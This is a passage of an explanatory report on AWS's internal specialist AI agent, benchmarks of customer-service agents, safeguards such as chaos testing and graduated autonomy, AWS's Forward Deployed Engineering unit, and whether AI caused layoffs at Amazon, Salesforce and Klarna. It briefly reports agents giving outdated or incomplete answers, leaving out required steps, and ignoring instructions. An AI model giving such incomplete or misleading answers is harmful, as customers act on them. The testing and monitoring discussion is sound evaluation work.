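Specialists also discover outdated pages while answering questions, such as when an account manager tells them that the website contradicts their answer. If the agent handles routine questions, specialists hear fewer of these complaints. AWS could make up for this by regularly sending them a sample of the agent's answers to check.

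The engineers who run each service could update its pages when they change it, and software could look for pages that contradict each other. Neither would capture everything specialists know. For example, an engineer who changes the key service may not know what specialists have been telling hospitals about it.

### An illustration: 50 wrong answers a week

The figures in this example are invented, because AWS has published none for the specialist agent. Suppose account managers ask it 1,000 questions a week and it answers 95% correctly. If they catch 10 of the 50 wrong answers, 40 reach customers, but if they catch 45, only five do.

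Account managers would probably catch wrong answers that look odd but miss those that repeat an old rule. Even Amazon's engineer followed the outdated advice.

At five minutes an answer, specialists would need 83 hours to check 1,000 answers, which is a full working week for two people. Checking only the 100 answers the agent rated most doubtful would take about eight hours, but if those included 30 of the 50 mistakes, the other 20 would still get through. This approach depends on the agent rating its wrong answers as doubtful, and it has little basis for doing so when an outdated page matches the question perfectly.

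Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A wrong price may lead to an awkward phone call, while a hospital that follows wrong advice about backing up a key could lose its data. Specialists make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would need their error rate, which AWS has not published either. But an outdated page can lead the agent to give the same wrong answer to every account manager who asks, whereas a specialist's mistake usually affects only that specialist's customers.

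### How service agents have performed in tests

The closest public test to AWS's situation is *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which turned real support tickets from a cloud service into 1,925 tasks. It gave the models up to five relevant documents for each task, chosen by hand. Another model judged whether each reply contained the key information from the human support worker's reply. The best model, GPT-5, solved 23.8% of the tasks that needed no tools and 16.7% of those that did.

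Those figures are for whole tickets. On individual replies, which are closer to what an account manager wants, GPT-5 succeeded about 40% to 45% of the time. It did much worse on long cases, solving 45.8% of tickets with one key step but 5.3% of those with five or more. The models were weakest when they needed to ask the customer for more information, and they tended to propose a solution too early. With the hospital, an agent might explain external key stores before finding out which of the three meanings of "keep our keys" the head of IT had in mind.

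*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find the right documents for themselves. The researchers wrote 698 documents for an imaginary bank and 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card. Each task required about 19 documents on average. A model played the customer, and an agent passed only if the bank's records were correct at the end. The best agent passed 25.5% of the time, and none succeeded four times in a row on more than 13.4% of tasks. Even when the researchers gave agents exactly the right documents, the best score was 39.7%, so better search alone would not have solved the problem.

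Newer models do better. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, lists a top score of 51.3% on the banking test, about twice the original best.

An agent can also get the right result but leave out something the customer needs to know. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, none of them among the strongest available, on 120 customer service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and healthcare. The models got the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they both got the right result and followed every required step in only 13.8%. In a typical failure, an agent filed a bank customer's dispute correctly but didn't mention that the customer also had to confirm it in writing. The equivalent for the hospital would be a correct answer about keys that left out the contract the hospital must accept first. The test is strict because one missed step fails the whole run.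 The model that judged the steps agreed with a human expert on 88% of a set of trial runs.

None of these percentages is an estimate for the specialist agent. Most of the tests require long conversations or changes to customer records, while an account manager often needs a single answer. AWS's agent may also use a better model.

Accuracy figures for sales agents are harder to find. AWS summarizes how a company called AgentFlo used AWS products to build such agents, and it reports a 12% rise in net revenue. That figure is a poor measure of accuracy, because a wrong answer can help close a sale.

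### Safeguards against wrong answers

Field Advisor cites its sources, and AWS monitors the quality of its answers, but neither reliably catches an answer that repeats an outdated page. Citations would help more if they also showed when somebody last reviewed the page and who was responsible for it.

Developers can tell an agent not to answer when it finds no evidence. This prevents some invented answers, but an outdated page counts as evidence, so the agent would still answer. For the hospital's question, a better rule would be to send both pages to a specialist when they conflict, instead of answering. The specialist could then answer the hospital and correct the old page.

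AWS could also decide by subject which answers need a person's approval. It describes a method called "graduated autonomy", in which agents gain permissions by performing reliably over time and lose them when their performance falls. Under this method, the specialist agent might answer pricing questions alone while a human specialist still approved its answers on encryption. Someone would have to keep measuring its accuracy in each subject, because a correct answer can become wrong as soon as a service changes.

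Ordinary monitoring can miss such errors because, as AWS warns, an agent's run can succeed technically and still return an incorrect answer. Developers therefore also test agents by deliberately giving them bad data. *Chaos Testing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, explains how to corrupt the responses an agent receives from its tools and check whether it tells the user that something has failed.

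Corrupted data, such as a missing field, is often easier to recognise than an outdated rule, which looks normal. AWS also recommends simulating inconsistencies in an agent's knowledge base. Testers could put both the old and new pages about the key service in the specialist agent's knowledge base and ask it the hospital's question. If the agent used the old page, they could correct the fault and keep the question as a permanent test, as AWS advises for known failures. A specialist would also have to update the expected answer whenever the rules changed.

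## The engineers AWS now sends to work inside customers' companies

When AWS confirmed the specialist agent in March 2026, it said the agent would give specialists more time for complex, high-value work. On 30 June it announced a new organisation for that kind of work, Forward Deployed Engineering, which sends software engineers to build AI systems inside customers' companies. Its jobs could have gone to specialists who no longer had to answer routine questions, so it offers a test of AWS's claim.

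A forward deployed engineer works for a supplier but sits with the customer's staff and writes software for them. The software company Palantir has had such engineers for well over a decade, and OpenAI and Anthropic set up similar operations earlier in 2026. Quartz reports that AWS will send each customer a "pod" of about five or six engineers for roughly 45 days. *Amazon's AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that AWS put the workforce in the "thousands" and planned to hire some people from outside and transfer others from within the company.

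AWS committed an initial $1 billion, which is not much for thousands of engineers. At $300,000 each, 3,000 engineers would cost $900 million in the first year. The money also has to cover cash and credits, marketing funds and allocations for partner companies, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). AWS may expect customers' fees to pay for some of the engineers, or many of them may already have been on its payroll. Francessca Vasquez, the AWS vice president in charge, gave some support to the second explanation. She told CNBC that AWS had "had capabilities over the years" and was now "getting everybody together in one business unit", so the "thousands" are not all new jobs.

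### Building a system instead of explaining one

Suppose the hospital has moved its database to AWS and now wants an AI agent that reads referral letters from family doctors and books appointments. The specialist agent might tell the account manager which AWS services could do this and which of them are allowed to handle patient data. Someone would still have to build the booking system.

A pod would start by finding out how the booking staff work. It might discover that two clinics mark urgent cases differently, or that staff have an unwritten habit of phoning the patient whenever a letter is unclear. The engineers would connect a language model to the booking software, agree with the hospital which changes the model could make without approval, and test it on old letters. According to an AWS advertisement, a Forward Deployed Engineer II is responsible for all of this, from gathering requirements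 to diagnosing failures once real patients depend on the system. Vasquez described the aim as "taking a true business workflow end-to-end" in Dotson (2026), *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption*.

AI does much of the building too. In its announcement, AWS describes agents speeding up every phase of a project while "human engineers verify and guide". Unlike an agent that answers salespeople's questions, the engineers have access to the customer's systems, are responsible for the result, and work near the people who can refuse approval. Bensinger says the job includes navigating a customer's internal politics. An engineer on site has a fair chance of learning early that the security staff have not approved a service, a problem the architect who used to work at Verizon ran into.

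The work also takes far more time per customer. If the 45 days are calendar days, six engineers put in about 190 working days in total, whereas the explanations the hospital needed about encryption keys might take an hour. By late November AWS was allowing for longer projects, and Julia Chen of AWS said she expected them to go into real use within 45 to 90 days (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production*).

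The engineers are supposed to become unnecessary as the customer's staff first watch, then help build, and finally run the system themselves. CIO Dive reports that the agents stay when the engineers leave. The engineers also install a "semantic layer", software that connects the customer's data sources and records what the data mean, so that agents can use them. AWS says this keeps expertise in the customer's code instead of with people who might leave. AWS's specialist agent is based on much the same idea, and the semantic layer could go out of date just as an internal wiki can.

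### How the job compares with a specialist's

AWS's advertisements from the summer of 2026 describe different jobs, though with some shared skills:

| | Forward deployed engineer | Specialist solutions architect |
|---|---|---|
| Part of AWS | A dedicated engineering organisation | The sales organisation |
| Field | AI systems | One technology, such as databases, security or AI |
| Customers | Large companies and public bodies, from the inside | Customers of many sizes, mostly as an adviser |
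| Main product | Software in daily use | Designs, advice, prototypes and guidance for colleagues |
| Running the finished system | Part of the job | Not among the advertised duties |

In *Forward deployed engineers*, an adviser to CX Network describes the engineer as a mix of business consultant, software engineer and solutions architect. Specialists already have many of the skills of a consultant and an architect, and some also have many of the skills of a software engineer. Amazon's *Sr. Specialist Solutions Architect* (2026), an advertisement for a database migration specialist, asks for someone who can work out why a customer's data is not copying correctly and build working prototypes with AI coding tools. Someone with those skills could plausibly join a pod.

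AWS has also advertised for a "Customer Deployed Engineer SA", a solutions architect who builds prototypes in the customer's systems. The job sounds much like forward deployed engineering, except that the architect works in a "sandbox", a test area where mistakes don't affect real users. Other teams then build the real system from the architect's decisions. For the hospital, the architect might show that a model can read referral letters, while a pod would have to make it read them reliably every morning.

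AWS evidently wants managers with a software engineering background for the new organisation. Amazon's *Senior Forward Deployed Engineering Manager, AWS Forward Deployed Engineering* (2026) states that the post is "not a Solutions Architect management role" and requires at least ten years of professional software development. This senior manager would lead 15 to 30 or more engineers, so the requirement may not apply to junior posts. But a security specialist who had spent the past decade advising customers would probably not qualify for this one.

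The specialists who plan sales would find the move even harder. In an advertisement for one of these jobs, AWS asks for five years in sales, business development, consulting or similar work, and five years of experience with core cloud technology. The cloud experience is useful in a pod, but it is not the same as working as a software developer.

AWS is still hiring specialists. Amazon advertised for an AI specialist on 18 August to help turn customers' plans into systems they could run, and AWS advertised for the database migration specialist on 28 August. These advertisements may be better evidence for AWS's claim than the new organisation is, because specialists themselves would do the difficult work. But they describe what AWS wants from new recruits and don't show that existing specialists do more of this work than they did before the agent. Specialists may have been building prototypes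 for years.

### Where the engineers come from

AWS has not said which groups its internal transfers come from, but its descriptions of the engineers suggest software teams. AWS says in its announcement that many of them build its AI services. Taimur Rashid, a managing director in the same part of AWS, said in Haranas (2026), *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead*, that AWS was combining "the software engineers who built our production AWS services" with its scientists. He added that AWS had already done such work for three years through its Generative AI Innovation Center, which builds AI systems with customers.

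AWS now sends some of these engineers to customers for weeks at a time, even though its specialists are supposed to call on them only as a last resort. It presumably thinks a large AI project justifies interrupting their other work, unlike most questions about encryption keys.

There is no public evidence that any specialist, current or laid off, has moved into one of these posts. Some may have, since AWS has said that existing staff would fill some of the posts, and companies rarely announce individual transfers. An AI specialist who writes code well would be an obvious candidate.

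Specialists who learned on 28 January that they were losing their jobs could not simply have transferred to the new organisation. Most US staff had 90 days to find another role at Amazon, and that period ended in late April, two months before AWS announced the organisation. The specialists could have joined the Innovation Center before then, or applied later from outside.

Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* describes extending the programme to consulting firms, whose own engineers will do some of the work with AWS credentials. A former specialist might end up at one of these firms. They would still have lost their job at AWS, but they would be doing the kind of work AWS said its specialists would do.

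### The emails to former employees

In September 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was asking some former employees to come back. Business Standard's *Amazon reaches out to former workers for AI, cloud jobs* (2026) summarises the report, which drew on recruiters' emails. In August, recruiters for the organisation that builds AWS's AI agents had written to former staff about jobs in AI and machine learning. One recruiter called the effort "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative", after Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president who oversees the organisation. A recruiter for AWS's finance department also offered one former employee a faster interview process.

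The people Amazon contacted included some it had laid off. The account doesn't mention sales specialists or identify any of the jobs as Forward Deployed Engineering roles. A former generative AI specialist might have received one of the emails, since "AI and machine learning staff" could include people who advised customers on the technology. A networking or storage specialist is less likely to have received one.

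Amazon replied that it had long rehired former employees across the company. Its spokeswoman, Haley Silva, said the company could consider people it had laid off for open jobs, depending on its needs. Specialists could therefore apply, which is different from a recruiter seeking them out.

The emails are also weak evidence that Amazon regretted its cuts, because large employers routinely rehire some of the people they lay off. The workplace software company Visier found that 142 companies rehired about 5.3% of the people they laid off, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). At that rate, Amazon would rehire about 1,600 of the 30,000 people whose jobs it cut in October and January. Amazon has not said how many former employees it contacted or how many returned, so outsiders can't tell whether its rate is unusual.

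### Redeployment or replacement

AWS may be moving its technical people to harder work, with software answering more of the routine questions while the people who used to answer them build prototypes, rescue stalled migrations or join a pod. The internal transfers and the hands-on specialist jobs fit this interpretation, but no one is known to have made the move.

The other reading is that AWS is replacing people who advised customers and sold to them with people who write software. Rashid's description of the engineers, the requirements for their managers and the emails to former AI staff fit this reading better. The January cuts fit it less well, because software engineers were the largest group on Amazon's Washington State list. Amazon was therefore cutting people with some of the skills AWS would soon look for, though they may not have had experience with AI.

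Staff totals could not show whether AWS moved specialists into the new organisation or replaced them. Suppose AWS had 1,000 specialists, now has 800, and has filled 200 posts in the new organisation. The missing 200 specialists may have taken those posts, or AWS may have laid them off and hired 200 software engineers. Either way, the total is 1,000 and AWS could say that more of its staff were doing high-value work. To tell which happened, readers would need to know how many of the new organisation's engineers used to be specialists.

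On the public evidence, replacement better describes where AWS is putting its money, but only loosely. A pod that builds a booking system for the hospital does not take over the specialist's job of explaining encryption keys. AWS also had good reasons to create the pods even without the specialist agent. Its rivals had them, and demand for such engineers and similar roles grew 42-fold between 2023 and 2025, according to LinkedIn figures cited by Bensinger. AWS can charge for this work, at a fixed price tied to results, while it treats its architects' advice as a cost of selling. The decisions to cut specialists and to expand engineering may have had little to do with each other.

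What happens to individual specialists probably depends on the skills they already have. Those who know AI or databases and write code can move into the new organisation or the more hands-on specialist jobs. Prospects are less obvious for specialists who were valued for knowing the answers, since the agent comes closest to doing their work.

AWS's claim in March was about the specialists who stayed, and the new organisation is only indirect evidence about them. Comparing how they spent their weeks before and after AWS introduced the agent would test the claim directly. If AWS's annual time study includes specialists, the company may soon know whether they are spending more hours on difficult problems or just answering the same questions with fewer colleagues.

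## How to tell whether AI caused a job cut

Suppose a cloud company lays off four of its ten security specialists in January, and by March its salespeople have an AI agent that answers security questions. These events could have come about in at least five ways, and in some of them AI had nothing to do with the layoff, even though the agent appears to have replaced the specialists.

### Five explanations for the same layoff

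The simplest explanation is that the company tried the agent in the autumn, found that it answered 40% of the specialists' questions well enough, and so cut four jobs out of ten.

Managers may instead have expected the agent to do the work soon. In January it was still a prototype, and nobody knew how often it would be wrong. The six remaining specialists have to do the work of ten until the agent is ready.

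The company may have wanted money for data centres and chips. Cutting any job would save money, so the four could have lost theirs even if no software could do any of their work.

The company may also have had more people than it needed, because it hired too many in good years or added too many layers of management. Amazon gave roughly this reason for its own cuts. In that case, the company would have cut the four jobs even if language models didn't exist.

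Or the company may have built the agent because of the layoff. In that case, the six who stayed could not keep up, salespeople complained, and somebody put together a tool to help them.

If outsiders could see enough of the company, they could look for different signs of each:

| Explanation | When the cut comes | Jobs lost | Later hiring | Service to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | After the tool has answered many real questions | Those with the most routine work | Few replacements | As good as before, or better |
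| Managers expect AI to do it soon | Before anyone has proved the tool works | Those that look easy to automate | Rehiring if the tool disappoints | Worse until the tool works |
| Savings help pay for AI | When investment strains the budget | Expensive or low-priority jobs, whatever the tasks | Mostly in AI, elsewhere in the company | Worse where people left |
| Removing layers or past over-hiring | After a hiring boom or a reorganisation | Managers and duplicated jobs | Few replacements | About as good as before |
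| A tool built afterwards covers the gap | Before work on the tool starts or speeds up | Any | Few replacements if the tool works | Worse at first, then better |

Some of these signs fit more than one explanation. If customers still get good answers a year later and the company has hired nobody, it may have a good agent, or it may have had too many specialists before the cuts. The most useful evidence would be a record of how many questions the agent was answering before January, but companies rarely publish that.

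The explanations can also combine, as when a manager who has to save money cuts the jobs an agent may soon do. A tool that came too late to cause a layoff can still reduce later hiring. If the company would otherwise have had to refill two of the four jobs, AI is the reason those two stayed unfilled, even though it didn't cause the layoffs.

Staff numbers are also hard to interpret without knowing the workload. AWS's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 39.3% higher than a year earlier (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If technical questions grew at the same rate, a company with ten specialists would need about 14 to give the same service. If ten could still provide it, software might be doing the work of four people even though nobody was laid off.

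### Amazon's spending on AI compared with its savings on staff

The third explanation plausibly fits Amazon because its investment has grown so quickly. It spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025 and said in February 2026 that it planned to spend $200 billion that year. It raised the figure to $220 billion in July, and Andy Jassy confirmed that amount in October. Most of this is for AI data centres, though D'Innocenzio notes that the total also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites.

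The spending has used more cash than the business generates. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, went from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. It had been $38.2 billion for 2024, according to Amazon, so it was already falling when the company announced its first 14,000 job cuts in October 2025. Amazon announced the second round of cuts shortly before the $200 billion plan. This timing is consistent with Amazon looking for savings, although Jassy said that the October cuts were not financially driven.

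The amounts fit less well, because the job cuts would save little compared with Amazon's capital spending. If each of the 30,000 office jobs cost $300,000 a year in pay and benefits, cutting them all would save $9 billion. That is about 4% of Amazon's capital spending for 2026, or a tenth of the increase over 2025. Cutting 500 specialists at the same cost per job would save $150 million, or about six hours of that capital spending.

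Small savings can still matter to managers because they recur every year, and investors worried about cash may want to see some restraint. Amazon's shares fell after the October 2026 results even though AWS had grown faster than analysts expected. But Amazon has larger sources of money than payroll cuts. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026) reports that the company was raising tens of billions of dollars in debt for AI. The same article describes Amazon's smaller cuts since January as streamlining after rapid hiring during the pandemic, which is the fourth explanation.

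### Salesforce: fewer support staff and more salespeople

Salesforce, which sells CRM software, has said more than most companies about how AI changed its own staffing. In early 2025 it began using its AI agent, Agentforce, to answer customers' questions on its help website. That September its chief executive, Marc Benioff, faced questions about having said on a podcast that he had cut his support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports his explanation that the agent had handled 1.5 million conversations, people had handled about as many, and customer satisfaction was nearly the same for both.

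Although that sounds as if AI was already doing the work, Salesforce denied five months later that it had replaced 4,000 roles with AI. *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company "did not lay off 4,000 employees". Salesforce said it had moved some support staff to growing parts of the business, left some vacancies unfilled and relied on natural turnover for the remaining reductions.

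Both statements can be true, because support can shrink by 4,000 people without 4,000 layoffs. The denial also doesn't rule out a smaller number of layoffs. Salesforce (2026) says it redeployed "hundreds" of support engineers. If that means fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 of the jobs disappeared in other ways. That is a lot to lose through resignations and unfilled vacancies within months, although turnover in support jobs is often high.

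The account names people who moved. Kristen Chuck spent more than eight years in technical support and now helps customers get results from a Salesforce product and passes their complaints to the people who build it. Ankita Piludaria went from support to contract renewals, where she can often deal with the technical problem a customer gives as a reason to leave. AWS said in March 2026 that its agent would free specialists for more valuable work, and these are examples of what that can look like. Salesforce chose both examples, and it sells the software that made the moves necessary.

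#### Three million conversations and 170,000 fewer cases

The published numbers support a cut of 4,000 jobs less clearly than Benioff's remark suggested. *AI's next act* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), an admiring commentary by two consultants, reports that Agentforce handled three million support conversations in just over a year. Salesforce's support caseload fell by 8%, or more than 170,000 cases, over a year, and the company saved $100 million at an annual rate.

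That is only about one fewer case for every 18 conversations. Without the agent, many of the customers who talked to it would probably have searched the help pages rather than contacted a person. The caseload might have risen without the agent, because Salesforce was gaining customers. Still, a count of an agent's conversations greatly overstates how much human work it has taken over.

The number of cases also fell much less than the number of staff, which dropped 44%, from 9,000 to 5,000. If the cases that reached them fell by only 8%, each remaining person would have to handle about two-thirds more than before. AI might have helped them work faster, or they might have had spare time before the cut. The figures may also cover different periods or count cases differently.

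The savings raise a similar doubt. The $100 million comes to $25,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs. That is far less than a support engineer in San Francisco is paid, but it is possible if many of the jobs were in countries with lower wages. Benioff's figure of 4,000 may also have included jobs that had little to do with the agent.

Salesforce reports that the agent resolved 63% of its conversations but doesn't define "resolved". Some systems could count a conversation as resolved when the customer gives up and closes the window. The satisfaction scores are better evidence that service did not suffer, but customers with easy questions are easier to please. If the agent took most of the easy questions, Salesforce's staff did well to match the agent's score.

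By contrast, ServiceNow, a rival with similar technology, kept the size of its support staff steady while AI agents handled 75% of queries, according to observers cited by Mitchell.

#### What happened next

If Salesforce had cut jobs because it expected too much of AI, it would probably have had to rehire. *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, by Holmes and McLaughlin in The Information, reported doubts about the technology inside the company. According to The Decoder's summary, *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, the models ignored some instructions and lost track when users changed the subject, so Salesforce came to rely more on fixed rules. One customer's agent had sometimes failed to send out satisfaction surveys, so ordinary software took over sending them.

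Salesforce told Bacudo that its confidence in the models had risen, that fixed rules were a deliberate choice, and that it had not reconsidered its decisions about staff. Its later actions fit this account. In June 2026 it agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, a company whose AI agent answers customer service questions (Salesforce, 2026). In August it announced its third round of layoffs of the year. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports that the jobs included technical-support engineers and that the official filings did not mention AI. The round was tiny for a company of about 80,000 people, but a company that badly needed to rebuild its support team would be unlikely to cut support engineers.

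Salesforce's new jobs were in sales. In May 2026 Benioff told investors that the company was "mostly expanding only in one area" and that its number of engineers had been flat for about two years. He said agents "can qualify, they can provide service", but the company still needed more people to sell. Burleigh (2026) quotes these remarks in *As AI slashes white-collar jobs*.

AI probably took over part of Salesforce's routine support work, and the company seems to have used the opportunity to move money from support to sales. It's impossible to work out from the published figures how many of the 4,000 jobs each change accounts for. An AWS specialist's job falls between support and sales, since specialists answer technical questions as support engineers do, but usually to win a sale.

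Salesforce also used an agent for sales work that nobody was doing. The agent wrote to people who had downloaded a document or signed up for a webinar, leads that salespeople had never had time to contact. It worked through hundreds of thousands of these leads and, according to Ferrazzi and Smith, influenced more than 3,200 possible sales. Nobody lost a job to this agent directly, and the extra leads gave salespeople more to do.

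### Klarna: automation and rehiring at the same time

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to shrink the company from a peak of 5,000 employees to 2,000, but set no deadline.

These two numbers are about different people. Klarna outsourced its customer service, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, so most of the 700 agents would have been on other companies' payrolls. Klarna's own staff fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year through natural attrition, according to Finextra, meaning Klarna did not replace people who left. Klarna had also announced in May 2022 that it would lay off about a tenth of its employees, but ChatGPT did not exist yet, so AI can't have been the reason for that round.

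In 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. Many people took the news as proof that the experiment had failed. Mitchell mentions reports that Klarna had asked marketing, engineering and legal staff to answer customers' calls.

Siemiatkowski disputed that reading. In an interview carried by OODA Loop, he said that the assistant still handled about 1.3 million requests a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people, and that the new staff were for more demanding conversations. He later described human help as a "VIP experience" and compared the new jobs to driving for Uber, because Klarna recruited some of the agents from its own customers. CX Dive reported that he still planned to reduce both Klarna's staff and its outsourcing in the long term.

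By November 2025, he estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. The Guardian reported that month that Klarna's own workforce had fallen to about 2,900. So the company was rehiring for one kind of conversation while it automated more of another and kept shrinking overall. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett said Klarna had "overpivoted".

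That fits two of the explanations. AI was already handling simple requests. For difficult ones, Klarna seems to have expected too much too soon, and service quality suffered until it hired people again. Rehiring is good evidence that a company misjudged part of the work, but not that it misjudged all of it. Judging by Visier's figures, some rehiring is also normal after a layoff, whatever the reason for it.

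Klarna's comparison with 800 people is a calculation rather than a count of jobs lost. It implies that each person would handle about 1,600 requests a month, or roughly 75 every working day, at a little over six minutes each. Requests that short are probably about a late refund or a payment date. The hospital's question about its encryption keys would take far longer, so Klarna's experience is better evidence about the account manager's simplest questions than about a specialist's hardest ones.

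### What employers tell New York State

Chief executives can easily adjust their statements to suit an audience. New York tried to get a more formal answer. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information when employers file a WARN notice. According to National Law Review, employers must now tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and those that tick it must name the technology.

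By February 2026, no company had told New York State in a layoff notice that automation contributed to its layoffs. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had filed notices since March 2025. Amazon had therefore told the state that automation did not contribute to the layoffs it reported there.

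"Contributed" is broader than AWS's wording in March 2026, when it said that AI "was not the reason" for the vast majority of cuts. An employer should tick New York's box even if automation was a minor cause. Amazon's answer and AWS's statement can still both be accurate, because the answer covers only jobs in New York, while the statement covered a larger set that might have included a few cuts caused by AI elsewhere.

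National Law Review suggests the result could mean either that AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or that it is and employers aren't reporting it. If automation had contributed to one in 20 of the layoffs and every employer had answered accurately, the chance of all 160 employers saying no would be less than one in 3,000. So either automation was very rarely a cause, or some employers did not count it.

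Employers could leave the automation box empty without lying. A manager who cuts a job because an agent should be able to do it next year may feel that automation has not contributed yet. An employer that cuts jobs to pay for data centres might consider that a budget decision. Ticking the box could also bring bad publicity, and an empty box attracts little attention as long as other employers leave theirs empty too.

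Even if companies answered honestly, the form would also miss most of what happened at Salesforce and Klarna. AI's clearest effect on jobs there came through vacancies the companies left unfilled or outsourcing contracts they ended. A company does not file a WARN notice in either case, although the outsourcing firm might have to if it then laid off enough of its own staff.

### What research has found about support and sales jobs

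*Generative AI at Work* (2025), the best-known study of AI in customer support, measured how much work people did, but not how many kept their jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents for a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. The assistant read customers' messages and suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore.

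People resolved 15% more problems an hour on average with the assistant. The less experienced and less skilled gained about 30%. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including what the best agents did differently, so it could pass on some of the experts' knowledge to newcomers.

If AWS's agent works similarly, account managers and new solutions architects should gain the most from it. Security specialists would gain less, because they would mainly be reading advice that specialists had supplied. The agent could still reduce the need for specialists on routine questions, even if it made none of them more productive.

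A 15% gain would let a company employ 87 people to do the work of 100. The data came from before ChatGPT, and the assistant could only make suggestions to a person, whereas Agentforce resolves cases alone.

#### Fewer jobs for young workers

Brynjolfsson later studied AI's effect on jobs with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and customer service and software development were among the highest.

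Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after the researchers allowed for anything that affected a whole company. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and employment held up better where they used it to help with them.

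Companies may therefore have reduced jobs mainly by hiring fewer beginners, which is similar to Salesforce's decision to leave vacancies unfilled. This suggests that experienced specialists are safer than new recruits, at least for a while.

The timing makes it uncertain whether AI caused the decline, which began around the end of 2022. ChatGPT had only just come out, interest rates were rising, and technology companies were starting to cut back after a hiring boom. The researchers removed much of the effect of interest rates and cutbacks by comparing workers within the same company. But they could not rule out that companies that had over-hired stopped recruiting beginners in software and customer service first, and would have done so without AI.

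Danish evidence points the other way. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, and matched their answers with official records of pay and hours. AI chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

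The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Danish data ran only to 2024, before many companies had agents that could finish a case without a person. An average over all workers can also stay the same while companies hire fewer 22-year-olds. And Denmark may have had a smaller hiring boom to reverse. Neither study closely matches the AWS specialists, who are mostly experienced Americans.

Surveys of managers suggest that companies cut support staff less often than the best-known cases imply. Only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner in October 2025 had cut support staff because of AI. More than half said staffing was stable while they served more customers. Stable staffing can still mean fewer jobs than there would have been without AI, as in the example of the company that would have needed 14 specialists but managed with ten.

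#### Sales jobs

Good research on sales is scarcer, and it shows little sign of a decline. LinkedIn ranked sales representatives who meet clients in person among the ten fastest-growing jobs in the United States in 2025. Burleigh adds that about 66% of companies selling software by subscription said they would hire more salespeople that year. A job ranking and stated hiring plans cannot isolate the effect of AI, and companies with new AI products to sell would need more salespeople for a time anyway.

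These figures are also weak evidence about technical specialists. A company could hire more people to meet customers while employing fewer to answer their questions. Salesforce's staffing changed in roughly this way, although its support staff mostly helped existing customers.

#### Layoffs made in expectation of AI

The most direct evidence for the second explanation is a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives around the world. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan describe it in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026). Of the executives, 39% said their organisations had made small or moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 21% said they had made large cuts for the same reason. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they had actually put to use.

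Large cuts, then, were about ten times as likely to be based on what companies expected AI to do as on what it had already done. This fits Klarna's experience with difficult conversations, and it helps explain why a company's layoffs can come before any sign that its tools work. Managers may have good reasons to act early. If they believe an agent will be ready in a year, they can stop hiring now and avoid a larger layoff later. But if they are wrong, customer service may suffer, and the six specialists left to cover for ten will notice first.

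In the survey, six in ten executives said they had cut staff in anticipation of AI, but none of more than 160 companies told New York State that automation had contributed to their layoffs. The groups and questions differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that employers' answers depend heavily on who is asking. Some executives may have described ordinary cost cuts as preparation for AI because that sounds more forward-looking, while New York's employers had an incentive not to attribute layoffs to automation. The survey also counts organisations rather than people, so it cannot show how many jobs were cut in anticipation of AI.
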